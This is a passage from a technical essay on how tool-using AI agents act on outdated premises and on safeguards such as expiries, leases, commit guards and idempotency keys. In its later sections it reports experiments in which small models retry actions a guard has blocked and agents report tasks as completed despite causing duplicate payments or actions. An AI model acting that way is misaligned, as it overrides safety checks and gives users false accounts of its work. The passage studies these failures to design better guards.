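Another approach is to predict where the robot will be when the new chunk takes effect. The controller already knows which movements it will make in the meantime, so it can calculate their result and give the model that predicted position instead of the observed one. If s is the observed state, a₁ to a_d are the movements still to come during a delay of d steps, and F is a model of how movements change the state, the prediction is

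ŝ = F(s, a₁, …, a_d).

*Roboclock* (2026), a robot benchmark, uses a similar calculation to make its tests realistic. It saves the simulated scene when the robot observes it and pauses the simulation while the model computes. It then advances the scene by the computation time plus a fixed control delay, with the robot still following its earlier commands. The robot's delay therefore includes the time the model takes to compute, but not the time the simulator takes to run.

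The robot can predict its own arm's movements well, but it is much worse at predicting whether a person will pick up the cup. Software agents have the same limit. A coding agent can calculate how its first deletion will move the later lines of a file, but the clean-up agent can't calculate that a colleague will start a job at 10:30.

### From games to offices and markets

These games change at every step, often in ways that matter to the player, while most office records stay the same for hours or days. In the worked example, an agent could think for nearly two minutes if its premise failed once a day, so the games make long reasoning look more harmful than it would be in most office work. Gaia2's tasks are more realistic, but they are designed to test timing, so its scores don't show how often ordinary phone tasks have tight deadlines.

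Doing nothing is also dangerous in many of these games. A snake that doesn't turn hits a wall, and a frog that waits in the road gets run over. For the clean-up agent, doing nothing only leaves an old file on the disk longer, so being late is less of a risk than acting on an old job list. A player can also restart a game, but the agent may not be able to recover a deleted file.

An agent at work doesn't know r or q(t) either. The harness could estimate r from past records, such as how often new jobs have referred to files that nobody had used for a year. Estimating q(t) would require measuring the model's accuracy on similar tasks with different amounts of reasoning. These estimates would be rough, but the result in the worked example isn't very sensitive to them. Any thinking time from 10 to 30 seconds gives a good result at least 67% of the time, compared with 72% at the best thinking time.

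Markets change as quickly as the games do, but traders seek out orders with old prices, while the cars in Freeway don't aim at the player. The stopping rule doesn't allow for this, so an agent that follows it will think too long when deciding whether to withdraw an order it has already placed.

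## Expiry dates on trading orders, leases and queued work

A trader who has to watch the market to withdraw an old order will sometimes be too late, so exchanges let traders state in advance how long an order should last. When that time runs out, the exchange cancels the order, even if the trader's program is busy or has crashed. Message queues, payment systems for AI agents and locks on shared files use expiries in much the same way.

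### Orders that expire

Every order has a duration under *Order Qualifiers*, the order rules of CME Group, a large futures exchange. The table combines these rules with definitions from *Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An order "fills" when somebody trades against it.

| Order | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Day | Until the end of the trading day |
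| Good-till-cancelled | Until it fills completely or the trader cancels it |
| Good-till-date | The same, but no later than a date the trader names |
| Immediate-or-cancel | Fills as far as it can at once, and the exchange cancels the rest |
| Fill-or-kill | Fills completely at once or not at all |

An order is a day order unless the trader specifies otherwise. Brokers usually set a time limit even on good-till-cancelled orders, often many months, according to *Trading Terms*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers.

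A trader can combine any of these durations with a price condition. A limit order to buy at 10 dollars fills only at 10 dollars or less. A market order fills at the best price available, even if that price has risen since the trader looked. The exchange checks the limit as part of making the trade, so the price can't change between the check and the trade.

A limit order has two protections against stale reasons. The exchange checks the price for as long as the order stands, so the order can't fill at a price worse than the limit. The expiry gives rough protection when the trader's other reasons, which the exchange can't check, stop being true. For example, if a trader wants a share because of a profit forecast, a day order might still fill after the forecast has changed, but it won't fill next week.

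Immediate-or-cancel and fill-or-kill orders don't wait at the exchange, but they can't remove delays that occur before they are sent. An agent that takes ten seconds to choose a price and then sends an immediate-or-cancel order is acting on a price that is ten seconds old. It also has to check how much of the order was filled, because it may have asked for 1,000 shares and received 400. None of the five order types can be set to expire after a chosen number of minutes. Unless its broker offers one that can, an agent that wants its order to lapse after six minutes has to send a cancellation, which may arrive after the order has filled.

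Brokers also adjust some waiting orders instead of cancelling them. A share price tends to fall when the company pays a dividend, so brokers automatically lower the limit on open orders by about the same amount, according to FINRA's guide. A trader who wants to keep the original limit has to say so. This works because everybody knows the date and size of the dividend beforehand.

### Stale quotes

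A firm that offers to sell a share at $10.00 gives everyone else the right to buy at that price until it cancels the offer. If news makes the share worth $10.05, the firm wants to cancel and other traders want to buy. Traders call an offer at an outdated price a stale quote. The offer is also invalidated, because it depended on $10.00 being a fair price.

Most exchanges handle messages one at a time, so the outcome depends on which message arrives first. If a firm tries to cancel an outdated offer while nine equally fast rivals try to accept it, the cancellation comes first only one time in ten. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this market design and propose that exchanges collect orders and match them together at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. A firm could then withdraw an offer at any time before the next match, and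 a rival would gain little by being a few millionths of a second faster.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured how common these races are. It used an exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel and so show who lost each race as well as who won. It found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British firms. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

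The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move). But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about 5 billion dollars a year across the world's share markets, and that a market design without them would reduce the cost of liquidity (roughly, what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%.

A language model can't compete at this speed, because one agent step of 3.75 seconds lasts at least 375,000 times as long as a typical race. An agent that leaves orders standing in a fast market needs a much faster program to cancel them.

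The people who accept an old offer aren't a random sample of traders, either. In the model in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, informed investors and the fastest traders accept a standing quote only when its price is wrong. This makes the risk of acting on a false premise higher than random timing suggests. Suppose an order has a 5% chance of becoming wrong while it stands. If its price stays right, the chance that somebody accepts it is 30%, and if its price becomes wrong, the chance is 95%. The share of filled orders that are wrong is then

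(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 14%.

That is nearly three times the original 5%. The same thing can happen outside financial markets. If a purchasing agent offers suppliers a fixed price for a month, the ones who accept will mostly be those whose costs have fallen, and by then the agent could have bought for less.

### Swaps with a deadline

A decentralised exchange is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Most of these exchanges swap one digital currency for another at a price that depends on how much of each the program holds. A swap may have to wait before it takes effect, and any swap that goes first changes the price.

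Traders protect themselves by setting a deadline and a slippage limit, which is the smallest amount they will accept. Someone who expects 1,000 tokens and tolerates a 1% loss sets the minimum at 990. The program checks both limits in the same atomic step as the swap and cancels the whole swap if either fails, although the trader usually still pays the network's fee.

Both limits are easy to set badly. Other traders can often see a waiting swap, buy the same token first to push up its price, and sell as soon as the swap has run. A trader who tolerates a 5% loss on 1,000 tokens lets them take up to 50. The deadline has to be fixed at the time of the decision. If the code fills in the current time when the swap runs, the check compares that time with itself and always passes.

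### Leases and late writes

A lease is a lock that expires. A program takes the lease before it changes a shared file, and other programs wait until the holder releases it or the time runs out. Without a time limit, a program that crashed while holding the lock would block the file forever. When *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) uses the term, it cites a 1989 paper by Gray and Cheriton about keeping copies of files consistent.

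When a lease expires, another program can take it, but the expiry doesn't stop the previous holder from acting. For example, if a program takes a lease on a file and then freezes while it frees unused memory, the lease can expire and another program can take it. Kleppmann notes that such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes. When the first program resumes, it writes to the file without detecting that any time has passed. HBase, a database system, used to have this fault.

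A program can check the expiry just before a write and still write too late, because it can freeze between the check and the write, or the request can be slow to arrive. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up every time a program takes the lease:

1. Client 1 takes the lease and receives the number 33. It then freezes, and the lease expires.
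2. Client 2 takes the lease, receives 34 and sends its write with that number. The storage server carries out the write and remembers 34.
3. Client 1 resumes and sends its own write with the number 33.
4. The server has already seen 34, so it rejects the write.

The server doesn't need a clock to do this, and it doesn't matter how long client 1 was frozen. But the server doesn't receive token 34 until client 2 writes. If client 1's write arrives before then, the server accepts it, and client 2 may overwrite it without having seen it. Sending the token with reads as well as writes would prevent this, because the server would then receive it as soon as client 2 opened the file.

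A similar rule could have prevented the AWS outage in October 2025. If the system that stored the addresses had rejected any plan older than the one in force, the slow Enactor's late write would have failed.

Leases can also fail when clocks are wrong. Redlock, a locking method that Kleppmann criticises, grants a lock when a majority of servers agree, typically three out of five. If the clock on one of those three jumps forward, its part of the lock expires early. A second program can then lock that server and the remaining two, so both programs have a majority. antirez (2016), the designer of Redlock, replied the next day. Kleppmann granted that the reply made some good points but kept to his conclusion. The documentation of etcd, a data store that programs can use for locking, also warns that leases depend on the clocks of both sides and recommends fencing tokens.

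Ordinary programs rarely freeze for long, but an agent pauses at every step while the model runs. A 30-second lease therefore lasts for only eight steps of 3.75 seconds each, which is too short to wait for a human approval. The harness could keep renewing the lease during the wait, but then nobody else could change the file until the approval arrived.

Fencing tokens also detect conflicts only with processes that take the lease. The clean-up agent could hold a valid lease on the old file at 10:45 and delete it with the newest token. The colleague's job refers to the file without taking a lease on it, so the server would accept the deletion.

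### Work that waits in a queue

Many message queues let the sender give each message a time to live. When that time runs out, the queue discards the message or moves it to a separate list for inspection. This keeps old work from running after a backlog, but only if the countdown starts and ends at the right moments.

The queue normally counts a message's time to live from when the message arrives. If the harness queues the clean-up agent's deletion at 10:45 with a time to live of six minutes, the deletion could run as late as 10:51, based on a job list from 10:00. It is safer for the harness to attach a fixed expiry time, counted from the observation. Here that would be 10:06, so the queue would reject the deletion immediately.

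The queue stops counting down to a message's expiry when a worker, the program that carries out the task, collects the message. If the worker collects it with one second left and then needs a minute, the action happens too late. The worker can check the time again, but Kleppmann's objection to late checks also applies here. The system that makes the final change should therefore enforce the expiry, as an exchange does with orders.

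The harness also has to notify the agent when something expires. If a queue silently drops the deletion, the agent's prompt still contains the request and no sign of failure. The agent may then continue as if the space had been freed.

### Payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards organisation. The protocol lets an agent pay for things while the user is away. The user first signs an open mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy and on what terms. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates together.

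AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry for open mandates that still lets the agent finish its task. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, however, the expiry field is optional. A sample mandate there lasts one hour and allows up to 200 dollars for a pair of shoes. The agent signs the purchase, at 199 dollars, after 19 seconds.

Like a limit order, a mandate can combine an expiry with conditions. The user can set a price range, a list of permitted shops, and the earliest and latest payment dates. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, whoever receives the mandate must check these conditions when the agent uses it, and treat any they don't recognise as failed. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* also requires the shop to confirm that the checkout in the mandate matches the latest version. If the basket has changed, the purchase fails even if the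 mandate hasn't expired.

Choosing the shortest workable expiry gives little protection when the task is to wait. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. That could take months, so the mandate has to last that long, and almost all the protection comes from the price condition. But as with a standing order on an exchange, the event that triggers the purchase can also be a sign that something else has changed. The price may have dropped because a better model has replaced the shoes, and the user might no longer want them.

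An expiry limits when an agent can use a mandate but not how often. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out that agents often retry requests or run several at once, so an agent could use one valid mandate to pay twice before it expires. They propose a program between the agent and the shop that records each mandate's unique number and accepts it only once. Version 0.2 of AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to.

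Simpler payments can have much shorter limits. x402 is a protocol that lets programs pay for web services in digital currency. In a sample from version 2 of the specification, the signed payment is valid for 65 seconds. An example in the documentation of Fireblocks, a digital-asset company, gives the buyer 300 seconds to pay a quoted price. The agent already knows what it is buying and at what price, so it needs only enough time to send the payment.

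### How to choose an expiry

Setting the earlier formula for random changes, 1 − exp(−r T), equal to the highest tolerable risk, e, gives the longest safe expiry T for a premise that breaks at an average rate r:

T = −ln(1 − e) / r.

For small risks this is close to e/r, so halving the risk roughly halves the time. The table uses the earlier example, in which each premise breaks once every ten hours on average.

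| Tolerable risk | One premise | Ten independent premises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 5% | 31 minutes | 3 minutes |

These times run from when the data was observed to when the action takes effect. If the agent read a copy of the data that was already four minutes old, a six-minute limit leaves only two minutes. If a premise has a known end, such as a sale that finishes at noon, the decision should expire at that time or after T, whichever comes first. The risk given is for an action at the end of the period, and an action halfway through has about half that risk.

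The tolerable risk, e, depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a fresh check. Suppose a check costs c, a wrong action costs H, and the check would catch any broken premise. The check is worthwhile once the risk exceeds c/H, so e should be c/H. If the check takes a dollar's worth of a person's time and a mistake costs 100 dollars, e is 1% and the decision can stand for six minutes. If a program can do the check for one cent, e is 0.01% and the limit is under four seconds. With a limit that short, it makes more sense to check before every action than to set an expiry.

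The formula allows too long an expiry time when other people choose whether the action happens. In the stale-quote example, someone was about three times as likely to accept a wrong order as a right one. If that ratio held here, orders would have to expire after about two minutes, not six, to keep wrong orders to 1% of those filled.

### What a clock can't tell

An expiry time is a poor substitute for knowing whether anything has changed. If a premise fails one minute into a six-minute limit, the action can still go ahead. The limit also blocks many good decisions. If a premise fails once every ten hours, 93% of decisions are still unaffected after 45 minutes. A six-minute expiry would block all of these, or about 13 good decisions for every bad one. In the earlier example, blocking every decision whose record had changed would stop only about three good ones for every bad one.

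A single limit also works badly when changes come in bursts. In the earlier example of 17 breaks in one weekly hour of maintenance, keeping the risk at 1% would require a limit of about two seconds during that hour and no limit for the rest of the week. A harness with access to the maintenance schedule could make all pending decisions expire when maintenance begins, much as day orders expire when the market closes.

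Short limits can also prevent work from getting done. Suppose tasks wait in a queue for 30 minutes on average, and their waiting times follow the same distribution that the formula assumes for changes. Only 18% of tasks would get through within six minutes, so an agent would need between five and six attempts per task on average. Each new attempt requires another observation and decision, and if every agent resubmits its expired work, the queue grows longer and more of it expires.

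With long limits, by contrast, people and programs may take an unexpired permission as evidence that the action is still right. At the same rate of change, a premise has almost a 10% chance of becoming false during a one-hour permission.

An expiry is most useful for premises that no program can look up, such as whether a user still wants the shoes. It also limits the harm when another check fails or is missing. A six-minute limit on the clean-up agent's request would have saved the file, because the request would have lapsed at 10:06, long before the owner approved it. But the request would also have lapsed if nobody had needed the file, and the storage would have stayed full.

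## Checking the premises at the moment of effect

At 10:45, after the owner approved, the harness could have looked up the job list again before sending the delete command. This would have saved the file, because the colleague's job had been on the list for fifteen minutes. But it would not have helped if the colleague had started the job between the second look-up and the deletion. Adding more checks doesn't remove this risk, because some time always passes between the last check and the effect, and something can change in that time.

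The gap between the check and the change disappears only if the two are atomic, so that nothing can happen between them. The harness can't arrange this from outside, so the system that applies the change has to use a commit guard, a check it runs itself at the moment the change takes effect.

A separate late check still helps against accidental changes. At the earlier rate of one break every ten hours, the chance of a break during a 0.2-second gap is only about 1 in 180,000.

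Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, compared checks at different moments on 10,302 tool calls proposed by agents. After the calls had passed a first check, a program changed some of the permissions, policies and targets, which made 4,403 of the calls invalid. A second check at the moment of effect stopped all 4,403 and let through the 5,899 calls that were still valid. This check had to cover both the action and the circumstances that justified it. Checking only the action let through 61% of the invalid calls, and checking only the circumstances let through 39%.

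### How databases join the check to the change

The simplest atomic check is compare-and-swap, an instruction that most processors provide. It writes a new value to a place in memory only if that place still holds the value the program expects. If two programs both read 5 and try to replace it with 6, only one succeeds, and the other has to start again. The instruction can't detect that a value has changed from 5 to 7 and back to 5. A version number that only goes up avoids this problem.

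The web has a similar mechanism, called conditional requests. Under the standard, which Fielding edited, a server can attach a tag to each version of a record. A client that wants to change the record sends the tag back in an If-Match header. The server makes the change only if the tag still matches, and otherwise replies with error 412, "Precondition Failed". This prevents a lost update, in which one client overwrites another's change without having seen it. http.dev's *If-Match* points out that repeating the original request after a 412 fails every time. The client has to fetch the record again, apply its change to the current version and send the new tag.

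Not every server supports the header. In a mailing-list discussion that Strauss (2025) took part in, one engineer argued that clients can't rely on a server to follow a condition it doesn't support. A harness can test for support by sending a harmless change with a deliberately wrong tag. If the server accepts the change, the header gives no protection.

Optimistic concurrency control extends the idea to decisions that depend on many records. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, divide a transaction, a group of reads and writes that belong together, into three phases:

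1. The transaction reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. The database compares the records it read with the records that other transactions have written since it began.
3. If there is no overlap, the database puts the private copies in place of the originals. If there is any, it discards them and the transaction starts again.

In the simplest version, the second and third phases run in a critical section, a stretch of code that only one transaction can execute at a time. This prevents other transactions from writing between the check and the change.

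Nobody has to wait during the first phase, which suits an agent that thinks for minutes. But Kung and Robinson assumed that very long first phases would be rare. Their database keeps only a limited number of past write lists, and a transaction that needs an older one fails. A transaction that keeps failing can be rerun while holding the critical section, which in effect locks the whole database against other writes. If that transaction belonged to an agent, other writes would have to wait for the model to finish.

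The older alternative is to lock the row of the table, which makes other programs wait before they can change it, so the program holding the lock can check the row and then write to it safely. With a serializable transaction, the database chooses the method and guarantees a result that the transactions could have produced by running one after another, aborting one of them if necessary. Either way, the program must read the premises again inside the transaction, because a lock taken at 10:45 doesn't prevent changes made between 10:00, when the agent first read them, and 10:45.

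### Version checks and condition checks

A commit guard can use a version check, which blocks the action if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it, or a condition check, which blocks the action only if a stated premise is false. Kung and Robinson's method resembles a version check, but they noted that other approaches may be more attractive when the database has information about what the data mean.

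Zheng and colleagues measured the difference on sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, promoting a snapshot, deleting an unused file and granting a role. Each has a written condition of the kind described earlier. To promote a snapshot, a single database command finds the row with the right name and sets "promoted" to true only if the row also shows that validation passed, the policy permits promotion, the data is intact and the snapshot has not already been promoted.

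The researchers paired each harmful change with a similar harmless one. In their main test, a script proposed the action that was right before the change. A second program then made the change at the worst moment, which was between the check and the write wherever such a gap existed. Each guard went through 3,520 trials on a PostgreSQL database.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
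|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Block after any change anywhere | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

Most of these figures depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose. Unguarded writes went wrong in 45.5% of trials because a harmful change occurred in that share of trials. The version check blocked the write in 80% of trials with a harmless change because four out of five harmless changes altered the record. The figures therefore don't predict how often either guard would block valid writes elsewhere, though they show that both guards worked in a real database under the worst timing.

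No guard could complete every trial safely, because the action was often no longer right. In a fifth of all trials, the single-command guards blocked a harmful write and the test still counted the trial as a success, because the other program had already produced the desired result. Apart from those, the condition check completed all 1,920 trials in which the action was still right, and the version check completed a third of them. By this measure, the version check did less useful work than no guard. The loss would be smaller in practice, because a blocked agent can usually reread the record and try again, which this test didn't allow.

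The row lock scored highest because it made the other program wait, so the agent's write often came first. The test can count this as a success even if the other program's change would have stopped the action.

In a second test, up to sixteen programs each changed records about twenty times a second, at random moments. At the busiest setting, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when one change in ten was harmless and 45.5% when seven in ten were. With seven in ten harmless, it safely completed 33.5% of attempts, compared with 77.8% for the condition check. A version check is a reasonable choice for a record that rarely changes for irrelevant reasons, but a poor one for a record that includes an audit counter. Speed hardly affects the choice, because every guard's median time was under a millisecond.

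A tag that changes only when the meaning of a record changes would be a compromise. *Semantic Validators for HTTP*, a draft proposal by Jurkovikj, describes such a tag and a header for sending it back. The server's operator defines which differences count and could ignore changes to an audit counter, but doesn't know each client's premises. If an agent's refund limit fell from 100 to 90 pounds, the tag would presumably change and block an 80-pound refund that the new limit still allows.

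### What the model should not supply

Zheng and colleagues also collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, and replayed them under every guard. This exposed a flaw the scripted test had missed. The version check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the version number in the model's proposal, but in none when it used the number the software had recorded at the time of the read.

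The cause was miscopied version numbers. Suppose a model reads version 17 of a snapshot but writes 18 in its proposal. The snapshot then fails its validation, which raises its version to 18. The two numbers match, so the check lets the promotion through. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had read, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Qwen and Gemma copied more accurately and stayed at or below 1.1%. The harness already has the correct number, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

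The model's confidence did not help either, because it hardly distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones. It was in the top tenth of the scale for 87% of proposals. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the three models scored 0.52, 0.41 and 0.57, and two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.49.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition check catches only the changes its condition covers. When Zheng and colleagues removed policy from the condition, the check let through every action whose permission had become more restrictive between decision and execution. It did the same when it read the policy from an outdated cache.

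A developer who tests a condition by removing one part at a time might conclude that a necessary part is useless. Removing only the part about intact data made no difference, because the check for an existing change caught the same cases. Removing both parts let through a quarter of the harmful cases involving half-finished changes.

The researchers then tried five dangers that their written conditions didn't mention:

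- the approval for a role expires
- somebody promotes a newer snapshot
- another replacement of the same credential begins
- other work uses up the shared quota
- a new job starts to refer to the file

The condition check let all five through in every trial. The version check stopped the first three because they altered the record. The other two involved the quota and the job reference, which are in other tables, so neither check caught them.

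Shu found the same weakness on a test suite that others had written. His mechanism stopped every invalid action of the kinds it covered, but across all 2,560 attacks it let through 25% of the invalid effects.

A version check doesn't require anyone to list the premises, an advantage that its completion rate doesn't reflect. For an action that can't be undone, a developer could combine it with a condition check by blocking the action after any change to the record, except changes to fields marked as harmless. If someone forgets to mark a harmless field, a change to it stops the action needlessly, whereas forgetting a premise in a condition check can allow a harmful action to go ahead.

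### The file and the job

The clean-up agent's checks miss the new job's reference to the file. In Zheng and colleagues' version, the written condition for deleting a file is that the file's own record shows no references. The colleague's job is added to a separate table, which leaves that record unchanged, so both checks pass at 10:45 and the deletion goes ahead.

The researchers tested two repairs. The table shows how often the system deleted a file that a job needed, in 100 trials of each combination.

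| What the deletion checks | Reference saved earlier | Reference being saved at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| The file's own record | 100% | 100% |
| Also the table of references | 0% | 100% |
| The same, after locking the file's row | 0% | 0% |

The first repair makes the delete command check the table of references. This would have prevented the deletion in the original story, because the job had been in the table since 10:30. But it fails if the two programs overlap, even though the check and the deletion are part of one command. In the mode the researchers used, PostgreSQL takes a snapshot of the saved data when a command starts. If the colleague's program has entered its reference but not yet saved it, the snapshot doesn't contain it. The delete command waits until the colleague's program has finished with the file's row, then deletes the file based on the old snapshot.

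In the second repair, both programs must lock the file's row before they do anything else:

1. The colleague's program locks the row, confirms that the file exists, saves its reference and releases the lock.
2. The deletion asks for the same lock and waits if it has to.
3. Once it holds the lock, it looks up the references with a new command, which gets a new snapshot.
4. If it finds a reference, it stops. Otherwise it deletes the file and releases the lock.

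If the deletion gets the lock first, the colleague's program finds the file gone and can report an error immediately, instead of failing halfway through a run. Neither order leaves a job that refers to a missing file. The lock raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. In the original story, the deletion now fails at 10:45, although the agent and the owner still believe that nobody needs the file.

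This works only if every program that can add a reference takes the lock. A database can enforce a similar rule itself with a foreign key, which prevents anyone from deleting a row that another row refers to. But both rows have to be in the same database, and the foreign key doesn't stop a program from marking a row as deleted instead of removing it.

Files and jobs often belong to separate systems that share no lock. The programs can still protect a file if each one writes its own record before reading the other's. The deletion program marks the file for deletion and then reads the job list. The job's program records its reference to the file and then checks for the mark. Whichever program writes second will find the other's record, so at least one of them stops. Both systems must make new entries visible to later reads immediately, so this fails if either program reads from a copy that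 lags behind.

### What to put in a refusal

After a guard blocks an action, the agent usually gets another turn. Zheng and colleagues tested what four small models do with that turn in 1,839 cases where a harmful change had caused the block and repeating the action would have been unsafe.

| Message to the agent | Tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a state read from a copy that may lag | 48.2% |
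| The version changed, with the true state | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the true state | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

The second and third messages both include the true state but give different reasons. Llama-3.2-3B repeated the action in 86.7% of cases when the reason was a changed version and in 13.3% when it was a failed precondition. It apparently treated a version conflict as a technical fault to get past. Similarly, in the medical-appointment test, stating plainly that the date had passed helped more than giving the date alone. Qwen3-4B repeated the action in only 1.2% of cases once it had the true state. Stronger models may behave more like Qwen, but the study didn't test any. The last improvement, from 5.2% to 1.6%, is below the five percentage points that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference.

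The message matters most when the guard is a version check. If the agent rereads the record and repeats the action, the request carries the new version number and passes even though the premise is still false, whereas a condition check would still reject it.

### When the reply gets lost

When a service refuses a request, the agent knows the action didn't happen. After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the service never received the request, carried it out but lost the reply, or is still working on it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe how it can guess wrong. An agent that repeats a payment may pay twice, one that assumes success may leave the bill unpaid, and one that requests a refund to be safe may get money back for a payment that never went through.

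Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials of such faults with nine models and six simulated services. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in just 0.5% of trials, because they first checked whether it had worked. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of trials. The check correctly showed that nothing had happened yet, but the original request arrived later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, duplicating the action in 25% of these trials, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

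Being able to look up an action's result sometimes led to more duplicates. When a service offered no look-up, the strongest models usually asked a human operator and caused duplicates in 13% of trials with a fault, compared with about 30% for similar actions that they could look up. Agents also rarely realised that they had caused a duplicate. In the main experiment, they reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials with a duplicate.

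Li proves that an agent can't guarantee an action happens exactly once just by checking whether it has already happened. Suppose a request has timed out, and either it was lost or it will take effect after a delay δ. Until it takes effect, the agent observes the same things in both cases. An agent that always finishes the task when the request was lost must repeat the request at some point. If δ is longer than the agent waits before repeating it, the agent also repeats a request that was only delayed, and the action happens twice.

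Waiting helps only if the delay has a known limit. When late requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one execution in 99% of trials. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait led to exactly one execution in only 84% of trials, and the average trial took 50 minutes.

### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if running it several times has the same result as running it once. Setting a price to 10 pounds is idempotent, but charging a card 10 pounds isn't. An idempotency key prevents a retry from charging the card twice. The client creates a unique label for the action it intends and sends it with every attempt. The service carries out the action only once per label and answers any repeat with the original result, so the client can safely retry without knowing whether the first request was lost or just slow.

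When Li gave every service this feature, the models attached keys in 98% of trials with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key after a late request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second.

The harness can prevent both mistakes by managing the keys itself. A model can pick the wrong key because of how the prompt describes it. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, always chose the valid key.

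*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. The harness should compute the key once and store it, because recomputing it in the next period would give a different key. Two identical payments in one period would get the same key even if the user wanted both, so giving each intended action its own number is safer.

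A key also doesn't check the premises. Suppose the first request for a refund never arrives and the harness repeats it half an hour later. The service has no record of the key, so it issues the refund, although the order may no longer qualify. The key ensures only that the refund happens at most once, so the repeated request needs a commit guard to check that the order still qualifies.

Even an idempotent action can do damage if it arrives late. In an example from Li (2026), *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, an agent sets a value to 10, gets no reply, successfully sets it to 10 again, and then sets it to 20. If the first request now arrives, the value goes back to 10. A version check on every write would stop the late request, but it would also reject an ordinary retry when the first attempt had succeeded, because that attempt had already changed the version. The agent would then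 have to find out whether it had made the change itself, which the service can confirm if it recognises the request's idempotency key.

### One approval, one effect

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) combines a check at the moment of effect with protection against duplicates. In its starting example, a user approves a single reimbursement email. Just before sending, the system checks that the request is exactly the one the user approved and that the relevant state at the service still permits it. If the reply gets lost, the approval stays reserved for that attempt. The system allows one replacement only after it has proof that the first attempt had no effect and that the service has blocked it from taking effect later. This addresses the difficulty in Li's proof because the system doesn't have to detect a late request if that request can't take effect.

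The researchers tested these rules with the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend. In 40 sequences, they cancelled a first attempt and then sent one replacement, with no duplicates. They also ran 30 races between confirming and cancelling a payment. The cancellation won every time, so the races provide little evidence about what happens when the confirmation wins.

In this prototype, the protection slows actions and reduces the number of tasks completed. The median action took 6.8 seconds instead of 2.9, and the extra time is about as long as one agent step. The strictest form accepts only the exact calls approved in advance. With it, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 ordinary tasks, compared with 41 without the protection. Most of the additional failures came from calls whose details differed from the approved ones. In a separate run, a looser form that allowed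 some variation and up to three uses led to 22 completed tasks, compared with 12 for the strict form, and still had no unsafe effects.

### Services that offer no guard

These methods all depend on what the service supports. AID-Guard needs a service that can permanently cancel an attempt and reliably report whether it took effect. Otherwise, it leaves the outcome marked as uncertain and blocks both repeats and replacements. A version check needs a conditional write, and an idempotency key needs a service that stores keys. Zheng and colleagues' results come from a single kind of database that they controlled, so they could write any condition they wanted. An agent that books a flight through somebody else's service can't add a condition to the airline's database.

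The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which services describe their tools to agents, doesn't help much. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools from its official registry. The standard descriptions can include a hint that a tool is idempotent, but they have no field for an idempotency key or for a way to look up the outcome of a call. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of a random sample of 2,766 tools had none of the safety annotations, including this hint.

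Some services let a client hold something for a limited time, such as a hotel room or a quoted price. The premise stays true during the hold, so the agent can think or wait for approval without rechecking it. An organisation can also send all changes to a system through one program that checks the premise and writes the change under a lock, though a person who logs in directly can still make a change between the check and the write.

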